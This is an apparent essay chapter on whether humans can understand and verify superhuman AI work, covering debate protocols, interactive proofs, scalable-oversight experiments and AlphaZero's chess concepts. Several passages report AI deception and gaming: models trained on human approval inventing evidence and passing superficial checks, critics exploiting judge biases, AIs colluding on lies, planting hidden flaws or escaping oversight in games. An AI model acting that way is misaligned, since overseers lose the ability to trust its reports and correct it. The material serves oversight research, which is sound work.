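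Charlesworth's own theorem allows for mistakes. For any person, group or AI system, either no computer program can reproduce its answers, or there is a particular question about a program that it cannot answer correctly, or both. Suppose a program can predict everything Anna will say. An engineer uses it to write a second program, which predicts Anna's answer to the question "Will this second program ever stop?" and then does the opposite. Any answer Anna gives will be wrong. Her sister can answer correctly because she only has to wait and hear what Anna says. The theorem therefore establishes a blind spot that a reasoner has about itself. An AI would have one too, and there's no reason to expect ours to stop us from evaluating its work in medicine or engineering.

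Yampolskiy also drew on the theory of formal languages, in which simple machines provably can't do some things that more complex ones can. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in a text of any length, because it can run out of memory for counting the open ones. He likened people to the simpler machine and superintelligence to the more complex one. But a person can keep a tally with a pencil. Yampolskiy granted that people with infinite time would belong to the same class of machine as superintelligence, but said they would fail in practice. That claim is much more plausible, and it doesn't need a theorem about classes of machine to support it.

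### From universal computers to universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, also started from the fact that people and computers belong to the same class, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers, who can explain anything that has an explanation.

The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Humans As Universal Turing Machines* briefly summarizes Deutsch's reasoning. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. It can therefore imitate any physical process, including those in a brain. A human brain is universal in this sense, so it differs from every other possible brain only in processing power and storage. People have been adding to both since they invented numbers and writing. Deutsch inferred that people can understand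 anything an alien or an AI can.

Everything before that inference is about carrying out computations. Suppose a clerk who has never heard of chess receives a sheet of numbers and a booklet of arithmetic instructions. She follows the instructions for five weeks, one step a second, and after about a million steps she arrives at two numbers that encode a brilliant chess move. She has run the program correctly without understanding the move or even knowing that there is a game.

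The clerk, the booklet and the paper together may understand chess, but only in the sense that a person sitting beside a superintelligence would be part of a system that understands its work. She would not understand the work any better by being part of that system.

Some of Deutsch's readers think this objection misreads him. In the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter argued that he can't have meant that running programs and explaining are the same ability, because some of what he wrote would then be unnecessary. The reply was that if the two abilities are different, the theory of computation no longer gives a strong reason to believe that people can explain everything. Experience can't easily provide one either, since people wouldn't notice an explanation they couldn't think of.

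Deutsch also argued that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something else, he thought, claiming that part of the world is beyond their understanding is no better than believing in the supernatural. McGinn's example of monkeys is a good answer to this, because monkeys can't understand electrons, and electrons aren't supernatural. Deutsch would say that people, unlike monkeys, are universal explainers, but that assumes what he was trying to show.

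Even if running a program did bring understanding, time would be a serious problem. A person who carries out one step a second, eight hours a day for sixty years, completes

$$8 \times 3{,}600 \times 365 \times 60 \approx 6.3 \times 10^{8}$$

or about 630 million steps. A machine that performs $10^{15}$ steps a second does as much in under a microsecond. One second of the machine's work would take her about 1.6 million working lives. If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly among themselves, they would need more than four days to match one second of it and about 43 years to match an hour.

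They would use a computer instead, as Deutsch recommended. But the computer carries out the steps, and people get only the result. Even if a computer simulates a storm quickly, a meteorologist understands the storm only when she finds a much shorter account of it, perhaps about warm water and rising air, from which she can tell what would have happened if the sea had been cooler.

The best reason for sharing some of Deutsch's optimism is that people are good at finding short explanations. A mathematician, for example, can use a theorem for years after forgetting its proof. If each new idea let her treat ten old steps as one, twelve layers of ideas would reduce a trillion steps to a single step. She would have to learn those ideas, though, and if each were useful only once, there would be about 110 billion of them. At one a minute, learning them all would take her more than ten thousand working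 lives. But if the same few thousand ideas kept recurring, she could learn them at university. So whether people can understand a very long piece of reasoning depends largely on how much of it repeats, and the universality of computers doesn't settle that.

The tools can also change who does the explaining. A review of Deutsch's book on the website Fourmilab suggests that these tools might eventually include "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If one of those descendants explained the universe to another, we could hardly say that people had understood it.

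### Who has to prove what

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019) defended optimism more carefully. They again separated representing reality accurately from comprehending it intuitively, and they also distinguished what an unaided brain can do from what it can do with tools. A shopper can hold only about seven items in mind but can easily buy forty with a list. They stressed that such tools can be combined in an open-ended number of ways. Twenty tools give more than a million combinations, and people keep inventing more tools.

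They therefore argue that anyone who believes in permanent mysteries should have to show, for each alleged mystery, that no possible combination of tools would bring us any closer to a solution.

That is fair to ask of McGinn, who claims that people can never understand consciousness, but it is almost impossible to do, since nobody can go through an open-ended list. Failing to prove that a limit exists is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Deutsch's claim is just as sweeping as McGinn's, and he would have to show that for every explanation, some human with some set of tools could grasp it. Wolpert thought that people could never definitively answer the question either way, and he is probably right about limits in principle.

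The wording of the demand also allows for a less dramatic limit, because a tool can bring people closer to a solution without ever getting them there. Boudry and colleagues distinguish hard limits from soft ones. We can picture a hard limit as a wall and a soft one as slowly diminishing returns. Suppose a physicist has to study until she is thirty to reach the frontier of her subject, and each further advance adds a year. No advance is too difficult to learn, but after forty of them she would be seventy before starting her own research. Better textbooks might bring that down to fifty. Soft limits can always move, but they still constrain the people alive at the time.

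### What a practical limit would look like

Suppose an AI produces one important discovery a day, and a team of specialists needs thirty days to understand each one. After a year a single team would have understood twelve discoveries and would have more than 350 waiting. More generally, if the AI makes $r$ discoveries a day and there are $k$ teams that each need $m$ days per discovery, the share that anyone can understand is at most

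$$\frac{k}{rm}$$

Suppose an AI makes discoveries that each take a team of people a month to understand. Thirty teams could keep up with one discovery a day, but a hundred a day would require three thousand teams. Without that many teams, people could still understand any discovery they picked out, but nobody would understand most of them because nobody would have had time to study them.

People can also understand something too late. Wolpert's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs caused the Dow Jones share index to fall about 1,000 points in minutes, before it recovered. American regulators took nearly five months to publish their account, and Wolpert says there is still no formal understanding of what happened, although people had written the programs and could understand each step in them. He expects worse from AI systems that make self-executing contracts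 with each other, and thinks people could not predict their behaviour even in theory. The theorem he relies on rules out a general method of prediction for any ordinary computer, so the AI systems would have the same difficulty. In practice, they might still react to events much sooner than people could.

People with too little time will usually settle for a simplified explanation. Yampolskiy compares this with telling a five-year-old that babies come from a seed and an egg that join in the mother's tummy. The answer is true but incomplete, and the child couldn't use it to treat a difficult pregnancy. He also warns that an AI could tailor false explanations to its listeners. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch an argument that this would be hard to detect. Many simple explanations can fit the same decision, and a deceptive system could choose one that makes the decision look harmless. People without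 the full record could not tell whether that explanation was the true one.

Researchers could measure how close people are to limits of this kind, though Brcic and Yampolskiy remark that nobody seems to have studied them much. Researchers could give experts an AI's discovery and time how long they took to apply its main idea to a new case. If better teaching and tools kept shortening that time, the limit would be soft. If the best experts worked for ten years with every available tool and still couldn't handle a single new case, that would be some evidence of a hard limit, but not proof, since physicists took more than two centuries to show that Locke had been too pessimistic about matter.

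## Can people check work they could not have produced?

People can often check work that they could not have produced. Someone stuck on a Sudoku can confirm another person's solution in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Wei uses Sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* as an example of a task far easier to verify than to solve. Another example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

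If people could check all of an AI's work by using it, the limits on human understanding would matter much less, because people could accept good work and refuse bad work without understanding how either was done. But a user who sees an app load her photos still doesn't know whether strangers can read her messages, and she would probably need someone to show her where to look.

### Finding and checking

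Suppose a hotel has to divide 100 wedding guests between its main house and its annexe. The family has sent 400 requests, each with three parts, such as "Anna in the annexe, or Ben in the main house, or Carla in the annexe". They will accept any arrangement that satisfies at least one part of every request. To a logician this is a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables and 400 clauses, and the number of possible arrangements is

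$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

A computer that tried a billion arrangements a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if an AI proposes an arrangement, the manager can check it against all 400 requests in a little over an hour, at ten seconds each, without knowing how the AI found it.

Good programs solve such puzzles without trying every arrangement. They rule out many at once and usually finish a puzzle of this size in under a second. But as the puzzles get bigger, the time that known methods take on the hardest ones grows exponentially, while the time needed to check an answer grows only in proportion to the number of requests. In computer science, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class where every "yes" answer has a short certificate, such as the hotel's arrangement, that a computer can check quickly. Most computer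 scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

The manager's check was easy because the AI had an arrangement to show her. If it had instead told her that no arrangement could satisfy all 400 requests, she would have had no arrangement to check, and no known kind of proof for such claims is always short. The same difficulty arises when an AI says that a program has no security holes or that a drug has no serious side effects.

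### Testing an expert with a secret coin

A woman who cannot taste the difference between two wines can still find out whether a sommelier can. She tosses a coin where he can't see it, pours him a glass from one bottle or the other depending on the result, and asks which bottle it came from. If both bottles hold the same wine, he has a 50% chance of being right each time. If he is right twenty times in a row, she can be almost certain that the wines differ.

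Computer scientists call this kind of test an interactive proof. Their standard example uses two networks, each with, say, a thousand numbered dots joined by lines. The networks are isomorphic if the dots in one can be renumbered so that its lines match the other's exactly. That renumbering is then a short proof that can be checked. But if the networks aren't isomorphic, an AI might determine this and have no similar proof to show.

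So the checker tosses a coin in secret and copies one of the two diagrams according to the result. She renumbers the copy at random and asks the AI which diagram she started from. If the diagrams really differ, an AI that can compare them will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, her copy looks the same whichever diagram she used, so the AI can only guess. Its chance of fooling her for twenty rounds is

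$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

She never learns how the diagrams differ, so the work is opaque to her, but she can check it without trusting the AI. She must keep the coin flips secret, because an AI that could read her notes or predict her random numbers would pass every round.

The method works for much more than diagrams. In 1990 computer scientists proved that a weak checker can get reliable answers from an untrusted machine by asking it random questions. This works for any problem in a huge class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the checker first has to translate the problem into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether an economic plan is wise.

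### Debate between two AIs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that could work in ordinary language. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

In their example, someone asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, in which each AI has attacked the other's weakest point, rather than everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali.

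The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI's best way to win is to tell the truth, because its opponent will expose any lie.

Irving and colleagues described what debate could achieve in theory by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$. Alice can win on a question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

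In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob says in $x_1$, she has a reply $x_2$, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. If Alice makes a single statement and Bob never replies, the judge can settle any problem in NP. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, and both AIs play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below $2^{100}$. Alice gives a total and says how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. With only this test and some arithmetic, she can catch a lie about a count covering more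 than $10^{30}$ numbers.

Bob could do this only because he knew which of Alice's counts was false. The original result assumed that both AIs had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted that an honest AI might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed debates that an honest AI can win with a manageable number of steps, even against a liar that can take exponentially many. The drawback is that the AIs have to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge, including the parts that nobody disputes.

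The AIs also have to be well matched, or a stronger liar might beat a weaker honest opponent. And they have to keep competing, because two AIs that both gained from deceiving the judge could agree on a lie.

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might simply side with whatever they already believed. They were more hopeful about unfamiliar concepts. A judge who has never studied a branch of mathematics can still check some of its steps, just as anyone can see that if every blick is a dax and Tom is a blick, then Tom is a dax. But the researchers admitted that people usually reason with concepts they can't apply so mechanically, and that an AI might slip in a statement that looked logical but wasn't.

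"AI Safety via Debate" reports an encouraging but very simple experiment in which an AI judge had to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two AIs that could see the whole digit chose the pixels, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Neither AI could lie about a pixel, though, and in most real disputes people have to worry about false evidence as well as false arguments.

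### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest AI can lose a debate even when it knows that its opponent is lying. The opponent can make a long, complicated argument for a false conclusion, to which the honest side has no short reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

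Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit primes can check in a split second whether you have recovered them, but recovering them is practically impossible. Suppose Alice claims to a judge that such a product is prime. She divides the 1,000-digit numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows this is false, because a quick test shows that the product isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, so when the judge asks which range contains one, Bob can only guess. If he guesses wrong, Alice's claim about that range is true. If he guesses right, she divides the range into ten again, and he would need to keep guessing right for about a thousand rounds.

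The judge could run the quick test herself and ignore the debate, but for most questions she has no such test. An engineer might be sure from a program's odd behaviour that something in it was wrong, and still lose a debate with an AI that defended the program's 10,000 parts one at a time.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to solve the problem by having Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's smaller claims is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that claim, and in the last round a human judgement settles whether Bob's estimate was off. Alice gets a larger reward the further off he was, provided she got the direction right.

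Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false but neither AI knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she then hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, his error in the next round is about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

An honest Alice can also suffer, because Bob can express doubt about many of her claims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. If each smaller claim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of changing from true to false or the reverse, then

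$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ must not be large. Imagine that 400 of 600 studies favour a drug. To remove the majority, a sceptic would have to overturn 100 of the favourable studies, or a quarter of them, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with a thousand essential steps is much more fragile. If each step had one chance in a thousand of being wrong, and no two errors ever occurred together, the proof would be certain to contain an error, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

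The mathematical guarantees protect the judge from false claims better than they protect Alice when she is right. An honest Bob can counter a false argument, even an unstable one, without much more computing power than Alice has. But if Alice is right and has only unstable arguments, she loses. The method would therefore suit conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than those that rest on long chains of reasoning. For long chains, a formal proof that a program can check, such as one written in the language Lean, would be more useful.

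The paper also shows how hard such work is to check. In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem of an earlier draft was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

### Evidence that doesn't exist yet

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to pregnant women, hoping to prevent miscarriages. Researchers then linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. Two AIs debating DES in 1950 could have argued about its chemistry, but neither could have shown the judge these cancers, which had not yet appeared. Irving and colleagues pointed out, when discussing questions too large to show a judge in full, that AIs can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals it. The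 same problem arises when the evidence doesn't exist yet.

The effects of a policy over several decades are hard to check for the same reason, and they also depend a lot on chance. Irving and colleagues pointed out that an AI could exploit this in a debate. Suppose Alice describes the next thirty years under a new pension law and, for each year, picks a convenient event that has one chance in ten of happening. If the events are independent, the chance that all thirty happen is one in $10^{30}$, but Bob, her opponent, can't point to any single year as unreasonable. He could describe another future that is just as plausible and much worse. That might persuade the judge that she can't rely on Alice's forecast, but she still wouldn't know whether to support the law.

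Judgements of value have a different problem. Suppose a woman has to vote on whether to allow blocks of flats on her street. AIs could correct her beliefs about how many homes the plan would provide or how much rents would fall, but she has to decide whether cheaper rents are worth the loss of a quiet street, and there is no further fact she could look up to check her answer. If an AI changed her mind, it might be hard to say whether it had informed or manipulated her.

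Many of the questions people would have about a superintelligence's plans seem to be of these kinds. Long trials could answer some of them, as with the therapy for ageing, if people were willing to wait.

### Is checking usually the easier job?

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, thinks that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, denies that this is true in general. The disagreement matters because, if Christiano is right, letting AI systems do research that people then review looks much safer.

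Wentworth's side has a counterexample from computing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A customer who wants a program that stops can get around this by refusing any program she can't check and asking for a simpler one, as long as a simpler one will do. But if the only cure for a disease is one that nobody can check, refusing it means going without a cure.

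People on both sides also use ordinary purchases as examples. Someone buying a fridge can see the price and measure the temperature, but won't discover in the shop that it hums at night or that its door seal will fail after five years. Wentworth thinks hidden faults like these are common. Defenders of Christiano's view answer that noticing the faults would still be far easier for the buyer than building a better fridge.

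I think both can be right, because checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard. If writing a safe program took a thousand years of work and checking it took a hundred, checking would be ten times easier, but nobody would do it. For the risk of a takeover, what matters is whether people can check that an AI's work is safe in the time they have, not whether checking it is faster than producing it.

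How easily people can check work also depends on the maker's intentions. An honest programmer can keep to methods she understands and write code that a reviewer can follow. A hostile AI could think of many flaws and insert the one that reviewers were least likely to find. Reviewers catch most accidental mistakes, but that is only limited evidence that they would catch deliberate ones.

Help from another AI could make work easier to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that people miss many of the bugs in a large body of code, but find it much easier to decide whether something is a bug once another AI has pointed it out. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of reviewers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. They said AI reviews of the submitted papers raised points that a person would have had difficulty catching, but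 missed others that a person would probably have caught. Most said the AI reviews hadn't changed their evaluation of a paper.

### Training AI to win approval

Companies often train language models by asking people to rate the models' answers, then rewarding the models for answers that people would rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied what this training does when people can't reliably tell which answers are right. According to the summary in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), people thought the trained models performed much better, but the models' answers were no more correct than before, and sometimes less. The models had learned to invent evidence, argue consistently for false conclusions and write unreadable code that passed superficial checks.

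Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding a model only for correct answers. The model answered more questions correctly, but people's approval hardly rose and in some cases fell. On reading-comprehension questions, its explanations were so unconvincing that people often said they were unsure. People can therefore reject good work as well as accept bad work.

Researchers still disagree about how much training on human approval contributes to related faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence that such training strengthens sycophancy is observational and doesn't clearly separate the possible causes.

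More recently, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to stop models from learning to fool their judges. The researchers trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker AI judge as the reward. The judge did not see the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could tell when it was wrong. Without a critic, the judge approved more of the model's solutions as training went on, even though fewer of them were correct. When a copy of the model learned to criticise the solutions, the judge kept roughly its original reliability for much longer.

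The model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of the problems at its best, compared with 72.6% for a second model trained without one and 77.3% for a third that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for correct answers. The critic's gain at the peak is small. It matters more that the first model's accuracy held up afterward, because nobody could have known when to stop training the second model without the correct answers.

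The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though such a limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. They mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model's answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

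### When a critic helps the judge

A judge also has to make good use of criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger AIs with weaker AI judges on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In one pairing, the stronger AI could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%. The critic raised that judge's score by 14 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to accuracy on right and wrong answers. This is fairly direct evidence that a judge can assess work it could seldom have produced.

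Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where criticism didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, taking its objections as evidence in themselves. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Perhaps their most useful finding is that a single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

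Human judges have done fairly well in the newest experiments, though from a low starting point. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people with no expertise in the topics, which included mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half began with a false belief about their topic. Among people who read a debate between two AIs, the share who picked the true statement out of two rose from 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, to 57.6%. Among people who talked to a single AI arguing for one side, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

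The percentages are consistent with groups of about 90 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. The improvement after debate is better supported, but more than two in five judges were still wrong afterward. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was a useful but imperfect signal, since even people who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time.

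AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of the same model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. People who plan to have AI systems check each other should therefore prefer a mix of different models.

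Debate may not be the best format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AIs work through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. This is worrying if people turn out to be the weakest judges in the future, because the method that helped the weakest judge also puts the two AIs in a good position to agree on a lie.

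### As the gap grows

None of these judges was very far behind the systems they judged. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as that gap widens. In the study, language models played four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it.

They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, on a website where people compare the answers of two models. If the ratings differ by $\Delta$, the weaker model should win a comparison with probability

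$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

so a model that is 400 points behind should win about one comparison in eleven. For a gap of that size, Engels and colleagues estimated how often the overseers would succeed:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
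| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge could get 50% in the debates by tossing a coin, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. But when the task was to find hidden faults, general ability helped the attackers much more than the overseers. Even there, the stronger models were better at producing faults that worked, but no better at hiding them.

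These percentages are rough. The models that Engels and colleagues tested, all from early 2025 or before, were at most 274 points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the trends beyond the data. The models were also playing roles. An AI that describes a clever escape in a game might be unable to carry one out, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. However, a superintelligence might be much more than 400 points ahead of people.

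To deal with larger gaps, people could proceed in steps, using a trusted AI to oversee a slightly stronger one and then, if all went well, using that one to oversee the next. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If ten steps each had a 90% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all ten succeeded would be

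$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

In practice the steps probably wouldn't be independent, because a hostile AI that got past an early check would then oversee the next one.

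## How do experts fare with superhuman chess, Go and engineering designs?

People have the longest experience with machines that outplay every human in chess and Go. Experts have studied the machines' games for years, so there is some evidence about how much superhuman work people can follow and learn from. Engineers have had similar experiences with a few designs found by computer search.

A game has a winner and a circuit either does its job or doesn't, so a program can score its own attempts millions of times while it learns. That is partly why researchers succeeded early with these tasks. It also makes the tasks unlikely to yield work that humans can't check, so the absence of such work here is little evidence about what AI might produce in a field like economic policy.

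### Perfect play, worked out backwards

An endgame tablebase lists every chess position with a given small set of pieces and the result of perfect play from each. To find White's wins, a program works backwards. It first lists every position in which Black is in checkmate, then every position from which White can reach one of those in a single move. Next it finds the positions in which every Black move lets White checkmate on the next move, and it continues like this until it finds no new positions. White cannot force a win from any position the program has not found by then.

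If $d(p)$ is the number of moves White needs to win from position $p$, and $q$ stands for any position one move later, the rule is

$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if Black is in checkmate} \\ 1 + \min_q d(q) & \text{if it is White's turn} \\ \max_q d(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

White picks the quickest win and Black delays the loss for as long as possible. The program contains no chess strategy. A second short program can check the finished table by confirming that every entry fits the rule.

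The longest forced wins get much longer as pieces are added. According to the chess news site ChessBase (2022), they take a little over 30 moves with four pieces (counting the kings), 115 with five and 262 with six. In 2012 a seven-piece table from Moscow showed a forced mate in 549. With eight pieces, the longest win that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found took 584 moves. People had expected more than 1,000 after the seven-piece result, but he had covered only endgames without pawns. ChessBase credits the 262-move win to Lewis Stiller's 1991 thesis. But the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote in 2000 that Stiller's longest win took 243 moves to reach a simpler winning endgame, and that Peter Karrer found the 262-move mate in a later database by the computer scientist Ken Thompson.

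People can learn the shorter wins. In 1978 the American champion Walter Browne played the side with the queen in the four-piece endgame of queen against rook, while Ken Thompson's computer Belle defended perfectly. Browne couldn't win within 50 moves, but he studied the endgame and won a rematch on the fiftieth move.

The longest wins are harder to understand. Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands the 262-move win no better than someone who learned chess the day before. He picked five positions from the 549-move win, each a hundred moves after the last, and all five looked equally far from victory to him. He thought that game contained at least 1,000 moves, counting both players', that he could never understand.

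This is one experienced observer's impression, but it would be easy to test by shuffling the five positions and asking grandmasters and beginners to put them in order. Guessing would give the right order one time in 120, and if Krabbé is right, the grandmasters would do no better. Guy Haworth, who keeps records of such endgames, was more hopeful and thought people might be able to explain the moves by chess principles. Until someone does, the longest wins remain opaque, though they can be checked.

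### Brute facts and exhaustive search

Gwern gave Manheim these endgames as an example of solutions that may have no explanation. Most chess ideas are small and self-contained, like a fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. Gwern thought the moves of a 50-move tablebase win follow only from the whole tree of possible moves. He called them brute facts, like the billionth digit of pi.

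Manheim replied that exhaustive search is different from intelligence, that AI is no better at it than people are, and that it soon becomes impossible as the options multiply. ChessBase reports that each extra piece has made the endgame tables more than a hundred times larger. At that rate, a table for twelve pieces would need at least ten billion times as much storage as one for seven. The number of possible viruses or tiny machines is far greater. Manheim argued that if the best designs in those fields, like the endgame wins, can be found only by exhaustive search, a superintelligence couldn't find them. If intuition can find them, as it seems to have found AlphaGo's move 37, a superintelligence might do things that people can't understand.

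Gwern's example shows that a provably correct solution can baffle the best human experts, even in a game whose rules a child can learn. The solution may still have an explanation. Another commenter suggested there might be an elegant way of looking at these endgames that no AI has yet been able to put into a textbook.

Manheim's reply shows that a tablebase is a poor model of how a superintelligence would outwit people, because trying every possibility works only on small problems. But a program without any insight into a larger problem can still alter its best attempt, keep the change if the result improves, and repeat this many thousands of times. This can find solutions that nobody understands, even when there are far too many possibilities to try them all, provided that each attempt is quick to test.

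### What world champions learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many of the patterns inside its neural network corresponded to human chess concepts. This supports Manheim's impression that people can make sense of AlphaZero's games. But the study searched for human concepts, so it couldn't reveal ideas that people have never had.

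To look for those, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared plans that AlphaZero chose with plans that it considered and rejected. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, $z$. The researchers treated a concept as a list of weights, $v$, that gives every position a score. For each pair of plans they solved

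$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ describes the position $t$ moves into the chosen plan, and $z_t^{-}$ describes the position at the same point in the rejected plan. The condition requires the chosen plan to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Minimising the total size of the weights leaves most of them at zero, which makes $v$ more likely to capture a single idea. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans meant to avoid something.

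This produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than one in five of the positions that illustrated the concept. Schut and colleagues trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

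Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
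| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. If they had learned nothing and the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, luck would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. However, no comparison group tried both sets without seeing the solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players might just have learned to expect strange moves, although world champions look for strange moves anyway.

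In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, waited for Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move weakened the defences around the black king, so the detour was not the waste of time it appears to be. The weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. People can follow this once they see it, and they already knew the general idea of provoking a weakness.

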